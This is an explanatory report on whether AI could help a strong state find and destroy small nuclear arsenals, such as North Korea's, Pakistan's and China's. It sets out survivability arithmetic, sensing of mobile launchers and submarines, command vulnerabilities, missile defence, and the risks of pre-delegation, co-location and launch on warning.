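# Small Nuclear Arsenals and AI: Credible Deterrence, Reassurance, Pre-delegated Launch Authority and Warhead Co-location

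## Why does nuclear deterrence depend on weapons surviving an attack?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply that would do the attacker more harm than the attack was worth. The threat is credible only if the weapons would survive the attack and someone could still fire them. The United States and Russia try to meet that condition with thousands of warheads spread across submarines, silos and bombers. A state with a few dozen or a few hundred has much less margin. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new worry for such states because it may help a stronger rival find their weapons, cut their communications or kill their leaders. Some may respond by letting subordinates launch, or by keeping warheads on or near their missiles, but both steps create other dangers.

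North Korea is the clearest case. It had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States had about 3,700 usable warheads. In 2018 Reuters reported that the US military was spending more on secret research into AI to help anticipate missile launches and track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere (*Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles*, 2018). According to the technology site BGR's summary of the report, a pilot project focused on North Korea, whose crews can hide mobile missiles in tunnels, forests and caves, and the Trump administration wanted to triple one programme's budget to $83 million.

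Funding research on a system doesn't prove that the system works, but North Korean officers can't test American software, and if it does work they may find out only when they are attacked. They would also find it hard to check a US promise not to use it. (Strategists call such a promise, whether made by word or deed, an assurance.) The officers have to decide how much of their force to risk on the assumption that the software will fail.

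### What has to survive

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the means of commanding them, rather than its cities. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. Survivability is the chance that enough weapons, commanders and communications remain after an attack for the state to retaliate.

The distinction between striking first and striking second owes most to Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who set it out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Wohlstetter thought American debate was wrong to focus on who had more or better bombers and rockets. A single outdated bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so a state could match its enemy weapon for weapon and still have nothing left to retaliate with. A 1959 editorial of the same title in Air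 & Space Forces Magazine concluded that planners should consider what they would have left after an attack.

Strategists have long disagreed about how many weapons must survive, as Christopher Clary recounts in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Early writers such as Bernard Brodie and P. M. S. Blackett thought deterrence was easy to achieve. The journalist Richard Rovere gave an extreme version of their view, arguing that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter answered that deterrence needed costly forces able to ride out a first strike or to launch during one, and he doubted that minor powers could afford them. His view prevailed in Washington, where Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, wanted enough surviving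 weapons to destroy roughly 30% of the Soviet Union's population, half of its industry and 150 of its cities.

Practice has often been closer to Rovere's view. Clary estimates that the superpowers needed ten to fifteen years after building their first weapons before they could reliably retaliate from their own territory. In the same volume, Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda find that India, Pakistan and North Korea at first relied on an uncertain ability to retaliate and wanted more over time. An uncertain ability can be enough to deter because an attacker has to be sure of destroying every weapon. Clary doubts that any leader in a crisis would feel that sure.

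Relying on the attacker's doubt is difficult because the defender cannot observe it. Reports of a new tracking system can frighten the weaker side without making the stronger side any more confident.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that an attacker could defeat a second strike in three ways. It can destroy the weapons before anyone fires them, and strategists call destroying all of them a "splendid first strike". It can disable the command network, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it can strengthen its missile defences enough to intercept every weapon fired in retaliation. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a RAND memorandum, set out similar requirements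 in 1959. It said that retaliation required surviving delivery vehicles able to penetrate defences, surviving decision centres, and a protected flow of information to and from those centres.

These methods are more effective in combination. Missile defences too limited to make much difference against an intact Russian force might be quite effective against the three or four missiles that a small arsenal could still launch after an attack.

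South Korea has no nuclear weapons and has built its defence around a three-part plan, which Nam, a former head of the country's Agency for Defense Development, describes in *Can South Korea's missile command deter a nuclear North?* A "Kill Chain" would strike when there were signs of an impending North Korean missile attack. Air and missile defences would try to intercept most of what the North launched. If a nuclear weapon hit the South, a punishment and retaliation plan would target North Korea's nuclear command. Nam says South Korean cruise missiles are accurate enough to hit a command post's window from more than 1,000 kilometres away. The plan calls for attacking the command only after the North has used a nuclear weapon, but the same missiles could be used on the first day of a war, and North Korean planners have to allow for that.

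A decapitation attack is meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order nuclear use. Clary explains that it appeals to attackers because one hit on a command post may prevent the launch of many weapons, while one hit on a silo destroys only what is in it. But it kills the people the attacker would need to negotiate with to end the war. It may also fail. Bennett (2026) points out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that in the 2026 war the United States struck roughly 1,000 Iranian targets on the first day and many senior figures died, yet the structure of government survived.

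AI could help with all three methods, but its most direct use is in finding weapons. States count most on mobile launchers and SSBNs (nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles) to survive an attack, because they move and hide. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if an adversary could reliably locate either, a state might become less confident that it could retaliate, increasing the incentive to strike pre-emptively.

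### Command, and the always/never dilemma

A missile that survives an attack is useless if the government cannot reach its crew. Someone has to detect the attack and tell the leader, the leader has to decide, and the crew has to receive the order and verify that it is genuine. The people, sensors and communication links that do this make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. The US Department of Defense treats the nuclear deterrent as only as effective as the network that commands it. Poorer states may have to choose between buying more weapons and improving control of the ones they have.

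The central difficulty of NC3 is usually called the always/never dilemma, a name given by Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) extended Feaver's work on command to new nuclear states. Because reliable data on their systems were scarce, he reasoned from the pressures that any such state would face.

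He described the dilemma to the US Senate 25 years later, in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Hardened communications and constant training serve the "always" side, because a rival who thinks a clever first strike would make an arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike first and early. On the "never" side, sensors inside an American warhead block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, gravity and altitude changes of a real delivery. Authentication procedures test whether an order really comes from the national command, and permissive action links, which are coded locks, make a weapon inert for anyone without the code.

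Every safeguard can also stop a legitimate launch. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe, so that a fault causes no explosion, from one that fails impotent, so that the country cannot retaliate when it needs to. He also describes a paradox of control, in which tighter control from above leads subordinates who find the rules unworkable to invent ways around them. Their superiors may not know about these workarounds or fully understand them. How well a lock protects a weapon therefore depends on the rules for handling its codes and on the people who follow those rules.

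States resolve the dilemma differently. Under assertive control, political leaders control both the weapons and the decision to use them, which favours "never". Delegative control gives military commanders the weapons and some freedom to decide, which favours "always". Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver add, in their chapter for Narang and Sagan, that every state must eventually hand its weapons to the people who will fire them, so states really differ in when they do this.

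Small nuclear powers feel the most pressure to ensure that their weapons will always work when ordered. Vipin Narang writes in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that some states cannot risk having a force that would be unusable in the worst case. According to Arceneaux and Feaver, a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed adversary make leaders feel they must use their weapons or lose them. This feeling weakens crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

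A state that wants more "always" can change who may launch, or where it keeps its warheads.

- Pre-delegation is permission given in advance for subordinates to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.
- Devolution is the passing of launch authority to a named successor once the leader is dead or cut off.
- Co-location is the storing of warheads at the same site as the missiles or aircraft that would carry them.
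- Mating is the mounting of a warhead on its missile; a de-mated warhead stays apart from it.

A state can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Authority to fire is separate from the ability to fire. A colonel with permission still needs a warhead, and a crew beside a mated missile that has no lock can fire without permission. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) connects vulnerable command systems with instability because a state that fears for its arsenal may take such steps to protect it during a crisis or war, despite the risks.

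### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate the world's nuclear forces in January 2026 as follows.

| State | Total warheads | Of which usable | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – |
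| Israel | 90 | 90 | – |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | – |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

The difference between the first two columns is retired warheads awaiting dismantling. "Deployed" covers warheads on missiles and at bases with operational forces; the other usable warheads are in central storage and need some preparation. A dash means none or a negligible number. The Chinese and Indian deployment figures are uncertain estimates that rely on indirect evidence such as submarine patrols. Even the American and Russian figures are less reliable than they were, because New START, the treaty under which the two countries declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

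The small arsenals of most concern here are those of North Korea, Pakistan, India and China. China has more warheads than Britain and France together, but it is included because its arsenal is small compared with that of its rival, the United States. The United States has about six usable warheads for every Chinese one, and even a Chinese stockpile of more than 1,000 in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian one, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Britain and France are of less concern because they are American allies and keep more than half of their warheads deployed, most of them on submarines. Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal, so there is little to study.

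The ratio of an arsenal to the rival's forces matters more than its total size, as a rough calculation shows. If North Korea put each of its 60 warheads on a separate launcher, the United States could aim two deployed warheads at every launcher and still have about 1,650 left. Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers, so India would need 252 warheads to aim two at each, more than it owns. By this crude measure, Pakistan has less to fear from its main rival's nuclear weapons than China has from America's, even though Pakistan has less than a third as many warheads as China.

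The measure is crude because the number of warheads is a poor guide to the number of targets. One missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos, and a state that keeps 60 warheads in two bunkers gives its enemy only two targets. Conventional weapons count as well. In May 2025 India used them against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both governments took care to keep the fighting below the nuclear level. An attacker also cannot aim at a launcher it has not found, so a small arsenal's survival depends on how many weapons, nuclear or conventional, a rival can spare compared with how many targets it can locate in time.

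## How far could AI help an attacker destroy a small arsenal?

Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), by hiding them, and by building enough that some would survive an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists at Georgetown and Dartmouth, argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and to protect. According to a short version of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

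That improvement owed little to AI and came from better missile guidance and from submarines fixing their own position more exactly. It means that hitting a target is no longer the main difficulty. In *Article Review 88*, a review of the Lieber and Press article, Ludvik (2017) explains that an attacker used to worry that one warhead's explosion would destroy or deflect the next one aimed at the same place. Accurate weapons largely remove that problem, so an attacker can aim several at each target and destroy whatever it can locate, and AI matters most for locating targets.

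Two recent accounts disagree about how much AI could help an attacker. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could make a disarming strike a realistic option by the mid-2030s, mainly by making satellites, drones and interceptors cheap. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, expect retaliation to remain possible because the physical problems are hard, defenders can respond, and a leader would need to be almost certain of success before attacking. Both accounts are mostly about the United States, China and Russia.

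### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has probability p of destroying each of N launchers, independently of the others. On average N(1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^N. The table gives that chance, with the average number of survivors in brackets.

| Launchers | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% (2) | 36% (1) | 82% (0.2) |
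| 60 | 0.2% (6) | 4.6% (3) | 55% (0.6) |
| 100 | 0.003% (10) | 0.6% (5) | 37% (1) |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has roughly a one in three chance of disarming a state with 20 launchers, and almost no chance against a state with 100. To be 95% sure of destroying all 20, it would need about a 99.7% chance of destroying each one.

To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to know where it is when the weapon arrives, and the weapon has to work. Extra warheads mainly make up for ones that fail. Two warheads that each work 90% of the time will destroy a known target 99% of the time, but if the attacker knows the location of only 95% of the launchers, p cannot rise much above 95%. The attacker could also bombard the whole area where a missing launcher might be, but that area grows with the square of the time since sensors last saw the launcher. A truck driving at 40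 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 15 minutes and within 20 kilometres after 30 minutes, which is four times the area. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area to search and attack by orders of magnitude.

The formula fails when the launchers share a weakness. Suppose all the crews receive their movement orders in one code, and there is a 10% chance that AI has helped the attacker break it. An attacker that reads the code finds and destroys every launcher. If the code is unbroken, p is still 95%. With 100 launchers, the chance that none survives is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 10.5%, instead of 0.6%. Building another 100 launchers would barely reduce that chance, because they would use the same code. The average number of survivors falls only from 5 to 4.5, so a planner who looked only at the average would miss the danger.

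Attackers can have shared failures too. If their software recognises launchers by a feature that the defender has learned to disguise, it will miss many of them at once. An attacker that believes it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers expects an 82% chance of destroying them all. A 10% chance of such a mistake cuts that to 74%.

### Finding mobile launchers

Winter-Levy considers finding mobile missile launchers close to a proven use of AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training software. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes a growing American ability to attack other states' mobile nuclear forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's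 mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made such missiles harder to hide than ever.

AI can only analyse what sensors collect. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time. It found that cameras could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases all at once less than 1% of the time, based on a year of hourly weather records.

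Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It would have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, though Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each covers about a hundredth of the area that one satellite in the 2007 system would have covered. Matching that system would therefore take about 2,100 small satellites, costing $10–21 billion before launch and data processing. This figure is rough, but it suggests that much of the cost barrier had already fallen with little help from AI.

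The defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoys that look and move like launchers. Fetter and Sankaran see more promise in making the launcher look like something ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked exactly like a common lorry. Even with the best satellite pictures, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. AI can also help the defender by generating fake radio traffic for decoy transmitters, with hundreds of decoys for every real transmitter.

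An attacker cannot know how well its software would work in a war, because the defender can keep some of its tactics hidden during peacetime exercises. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis said it would also be difficult to combine all the data very reliably and get the result to the right people in time. He expected North Korea to find a countermeasure to whatever the United States developed.

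These countermeasures have limits, especially in a small country. A disguised launcher would stand out where there are few heavy lorries. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, North Korean missile bases mostly lie in narrow dead-end valleys and keep their launchers underground. The rock protects the launchers while they stay inside, but an attacker can watch the valley's only exit. Fetter and Sankaran add that even occasional surveillance might detect a force preparing to leave its bases, which would tempt an attacker to strike before the force dispersed.

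The size of the country also matters. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover, and Ludvik notes that they concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Their analysis is therefore more relevant to North Korea than to deterrence between great powers.

### Finding submarines

An SSBN at sea is much harder to find than a truck. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. Winter-Levy describes how AI might help find them. Software would combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites looking for wakes, while underwater drones patrolled. Pimpale proposes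 a similar system in which radar satellites would look for wakes, satellites with lasers would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and drones would follow whatever the satellites found.

An attacker would struggle to find a submarine by its wake. Fetter and Sankaran say that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Since an SSBN can patrol slowly and stay deep, more satellites or better software would not help the attacker much.

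Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that no algorithm can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, because making a detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. He also argues that new sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. China and Russia keep their SSBNs in protected waters close to their coasts, so they can use the same technology to find American attack submarines hunting those SSBNs. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and would need them for many other tasks in a war. Stefanick expects American, Chinese and Russian SSBNs to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

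The more recent *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It examined the technologies in this debate, including quantum sensors and satellites. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and it did so gradually. Pimpale, writing at about the same time, argues the opposite, but the physical evidence favours Sanchez and Stefanick. Drones that could follow a submarine for weeks would most seriously challenge their view, but Pimpale acknowledges that such drones still struggle to operate on their own.

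Neither study gives a small nuclear power much reason to think its submarines would survive. A summary of Sanchez's article limits the finding to SSBN forces that are "currently survivable", and Cote (2019) warns that survival at sea depends greatly on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet SSBN on patrol. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean, and a country building its first SSBNs may have both problems. With only one or two boats, it may also have none at sea on a given day, and Stefanick assumes that satellites can see any submarine in port.

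### Attacking command and communications

Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack on NC3 is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or stop orders from reaching crews. Even a delay could help if it gave the attacker time to find and destroy more launchers. Pimpale is more cautious about cyber attack than about satellites. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but could use AI that finds software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic demonstrated with its Mythos model, to confuse or slow the defender.

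Nuclear weapons themselves are poor targets for hackers. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who write about AI and law, point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons are simple devices by today's standards and that American ones are not on any network. They think the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed, but they warn against assuming that a powerful enough AI can do anything.

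Command systems are usually protected by redundancy, and according to Lalwani some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An intruder would also have to stay inside a network for a long time, constantly risking discovery, and could not test its malware on the real target without seeming to start a war. Even cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

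A poor state has less redundancy, but it may also have less software to attack. Field telephones and couriers have no software to hack, though bombs can cut a telephone line and a courier may arrive too late. Fetter and Sankaran think that large constellations of small communication satellites would make nuclear command much harder to disrupt. But the largest constellation belongs to SpaceX, an American company, so North Korea could hardly use it to send launch orders.

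### Intercepting what is left

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale calls current American missile defences grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. Pimpale's judgement is fair for a Russian attack, but not for the few missiles that a small force might have left.

If the defence fires four interceptors at every missile that the survivors launch, each missile has about a 4% chance of getting past all four (0.45⁴). With p at 95%, as in the earlier case, the chance that nothing reaches the United States is then 96% for a force of 20 single-warhead launchers, 88% for 60 and 81% for 100, compared with 36%, 4.6% and 0.6% without interceptors. The 44 interceptors would be enough for eleven missiles, well above the average number of survivors in each case.

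As before, the calculation assumes that separate shots are independent, which they may not be. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three. If there is a 30% chance that the decoys defeat the whole system, the figure for 60 launchers falls from 88% to about 63%. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy notes that it would need reliable data on the decoys, and the countries that build them can hide their tests or stage misleading ones. Those countries could also avoid the interceptors by using undersea drones or trying to smuggle a weapon in. These interceptors protect the United States, not Seoul or Tokyo, which North Korea can reach with shorter-range missiles.

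Pimpale thinks AI could lead to a far larger missile defence, with thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. The obstacle has been the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other adds. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, stopping them would be cheaper.

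The cost ratio protects North Korea less than it protects Russia or China. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's. That comes to about $58 billion for each of North Korea's 60 warheads, which would ordinarily be a very poor trade for the defender. But the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of the North's, so they could outspend it if they chose, even if stopping each missile cost them far more than the missile cost the North.

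### Could AI make the hardware cheap?

Pimpale's forecast depends on AI cutting the cost of developing and building military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s. As evidence, he says aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales account for another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on producing what they sell, including materials, parts, technicians and some engineers. He also says that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

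These figures do not quite support a tenfold reduction. If AI did all the research, administration and sales at no cost, spending would still be 31–51% of its original level. To cut it to a tenth, companies would also have to reduce production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper for the same reasons as finished products, and the star tracker shows how that could happen. But this is the least certain step in the argument. With only a twofold or threefold saving, interceptors would still cost more than missiles in his example, where they start out ten times as expensive.

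Two of his assumptions about AI have come to look outdated since June 2026. In the longer essay, he starts from systems that could complete hour-long software tasks 80% of the time and expects AI to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on these tasks may be below 80%, but his timetable for software now looks slow. He also expects countries without a strong AI industry to depend on downloadable models several years behind the best. The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are only months behind, so a weak state could use fairly advanced AI to design decoys or check its own software for flaws.

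Pimpale accepts that even with faster software, research will eventually have to wait for physical experiments, and the attacker would still have to build, launch and test 100,000 interceptors. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm its rival. Defenders may be even slower. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020 and due to be finished in 2031. If AI speeds up science a great deal, defenders building at that pace may be unable to fix weaknesses in time.

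Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this reasoning. They think deterrence is at risk when AI progress gives one side a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt, and that very rapid progress could open "windows of vulnerability". But they doubt that armed forces would absorb new technology so quickly, since an attacker must revise its plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming its target. James Fearon, whose paper appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even AI as capable as people across most tasks will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

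The two sides differ most over large systems that take years to build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case on these, because rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to respond. Their case is weaker for software that analyses data the United States already collects. Winter-Levy himself says that rivals might not know about a breakthrough of this kind.

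### How sure must an attacker be?

Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply believe advisers who said an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target, and being wrong about a few weapons could lead to the loss of several cities.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about those few weapons. Most academics hold that an attack is senseless unless it destroys nearly every weapon, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese force would devastate the United States. In the earlier arithmetic, their measure is p^N, the chance of destroying the whole arsenal. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, so its measure is N(1 − p), the expected number of surviving launchers.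 The choice between these standards matters more for small arsenals. Destroying 95% of 1,000 launchers leaves 50, which is a catastrophe by either standard, while destroying 95% of 20 leaves one, and interceptors may stop its missile.

China's history suggests that deterrence can work even when retaliation is far from certain. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang modelled attacks on China's forces by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases, and Wu concludes that Beijing sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he calls the principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China needs only to keep its rival from being confident of destroying the whole Chinese arsenal. The abstract for Wu's talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2019) adds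 that the United States is very unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength.

Ludvik also finds that stronger states have several times considered disarming a small nuclear power, but no historical crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to strike first ended in such an attack. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, along with alliances, norms and geography, so the record does not show that a few vulnerable nuclear weapons were enough on their own to prevent an attack. There have been few such crises, and in none of them did the stronger state have AI that appeared to locate the whole arsenal. If uncertainty has helped to protect small arsenals, software that makes leaders feel certain they have found every weapon is dangerous even when it is wrong.

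### What carries over to a small arsenal

Pimpale mentions the smaller nuclear powers only briefly, saying that an attacker would use largely the same tactics against them. Many of the reassuring arguments are weaker for these states. A state with 50 to 200 warheads and few or no submarines gains little from the evidence that SSBNs are hard to find. If its early warning is weak, it cannot count on launching before the attack lands, so the attacker has one less thing to defeat. Such a state also has fewer launchers and usually less land to hide them in.

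The danger also depends on whether the small arsenal's missiles have left their bases. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are fixed targets. The same would be true of any small force that keeps its launchers at base. N in the formula would then count bases and storage sites, and an attacker with a good list of them would hardly need AI. AI adds more once the launchers have dispersed in a crisis, because dispersal is the traditional way to keep them from being fixed targets.

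Some of the four states are more exposed than others. North Korea is the strongest case for concern because it has a small territory and a very rich, technically advanced rival. China has far more land, money and AI expertise, and Wu's findings suggest that it could keep at least the uncertain deterrent it had in 2010. India and Pakistan worry about each other as well as about larger powers, but Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly carry out the strike he describes. Even if India had a 95% chance of destroying each of Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.2%.

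North Korea can watch for new satellites and interceptors, which are hard to hide. But better software could raise an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 90% to 99% without any outward sign. Against 20 dispersed launchers, that would raise the chance of destroying all of them from 12% to 82%.

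## What can a small nuclear power do when it fears for its arsenal?

A government can fear for its arsenal without proof that a rival's AI works. Because the rival keeps its software secret, planners have good reason to assume the worst. Waiting for evidence is also risky. If a rival needed only the two to five years that Pimpale estimates, a government that ordered submarines only after the rival pulled ahead would be too late. If the submarines took eleven years, like the first American Columbia-class boat, the government could be vulnerable for six to nine years.

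Some nuclear powers have begun to fear for their arsenals before the technology that might threaten them is ready. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), cites a 2018 Tsinghua University paper that described China and Russia as increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers, though it had not yet matured. In the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for road-mobile missiles in case AI and new sensors exposed American submarines, which are still very hard to find. Pimpale thinks that believing in such threats could be enough to lead major powers to expand their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, before anyone has built the hardware for a disarming strike.

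If a state's fear for its arsenal is mistaken, the harm depends on how it responds. Building tunnels it doesn't need wastes money, but pre-delegating launch authority adds a risk of accidental or unauthorised use for as long as the order stands.

### Comparing the options

The table shows which of the three threats to retaliation (disarming, decapitation or interception) each option counters. The costs and times are rough judgements for a state that already has working warheads and missiles.

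| Option | Threat it counters | Cost | Time needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Disarming, interception | High | Years | Rivals build more in reply |
| Dispersal and decoys | Disarming | Low to moderate | Hours to disperse; months or years to build decoys and launchers | Dispersal looks like preparation for an attack |
| Tunnels | Disarming, decapitation | Moderate to high | Years | An attacker can watch or block the exits |
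| Submarines | Disarming | Very high | A decade or more | A rival may trail the first, noisy boats |
| Launch on warning | Disarming, decapitation, some interception | High | Years | Launch on a false alarm |
| Pre-delegation | Decapitation | Very low | Days | Mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Co-location or mating | Disarming, by cutting the time to launch or disperse | Low | Days to weeks | Accident, theft or unauthorised launch |
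| Automated retaliation | Decapitation | Moderate | Months to years | A fault starts a war that nobody chose |

Because pre-delegation does not hide launchers, it helps only if some weapons outlast the leadership or if crews are allowed to launch as soon as they see an attack begin.

Extra warheads help most against interceptors, because a defender can run out of interceptors. According to Su and colleagues, Pakistan has worked on fitting several warheads to each medium-range missile, partly in response to India's missile defences. This gives Indian interceptors more warheads to stop, but Pakistan would also lose more warheads with every launcher that India found and destroyed.

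### Quick orders and slow submarines

A leader can sign an order pre-delegating launch authority in an afternoon, and troops can move warheads to a missile base within days if the base has storage for them. Doing either safely takes longer because officers need training, reliable communications and perhaps coded locks. A frightened government can still give the order before adding these safeguards.

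Large weapons programmes are slow even in the richest nuclear states, and a poor state building its first missile submarine could hardly count on doing better. Kristensen and Korda report that the Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late. Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed.

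A government may therefore choose the quick and cheap options first, especially in a crisis. It can also combine them with slower ones, for instance by giving commanders advance authority to launch while workers dig tunnels. It could revoke that authority once the tunnels were ready, but it might not, because officers would by then have planned and trained around it.

### How launch on warning works

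Launch on warning is attractive to a state that can no longer hide its missiles, because their location matters much less if they leave before the attack lands. American officials often call their own version "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues consider the term misleading, because the American missiles would still leave before any attacking warhead exploded.

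A small nuclear power can plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attacker's land. Satellites with infrared detectors first see the heat of the attacker's rocket engines, and ground radars later pick up the missiles and measure their paths. Using both reduces the risk of error, since a fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real, and the leader then decides whether to fire. The country's own missiles must already carry their warheads, because there would be no time to fit them after the warning.

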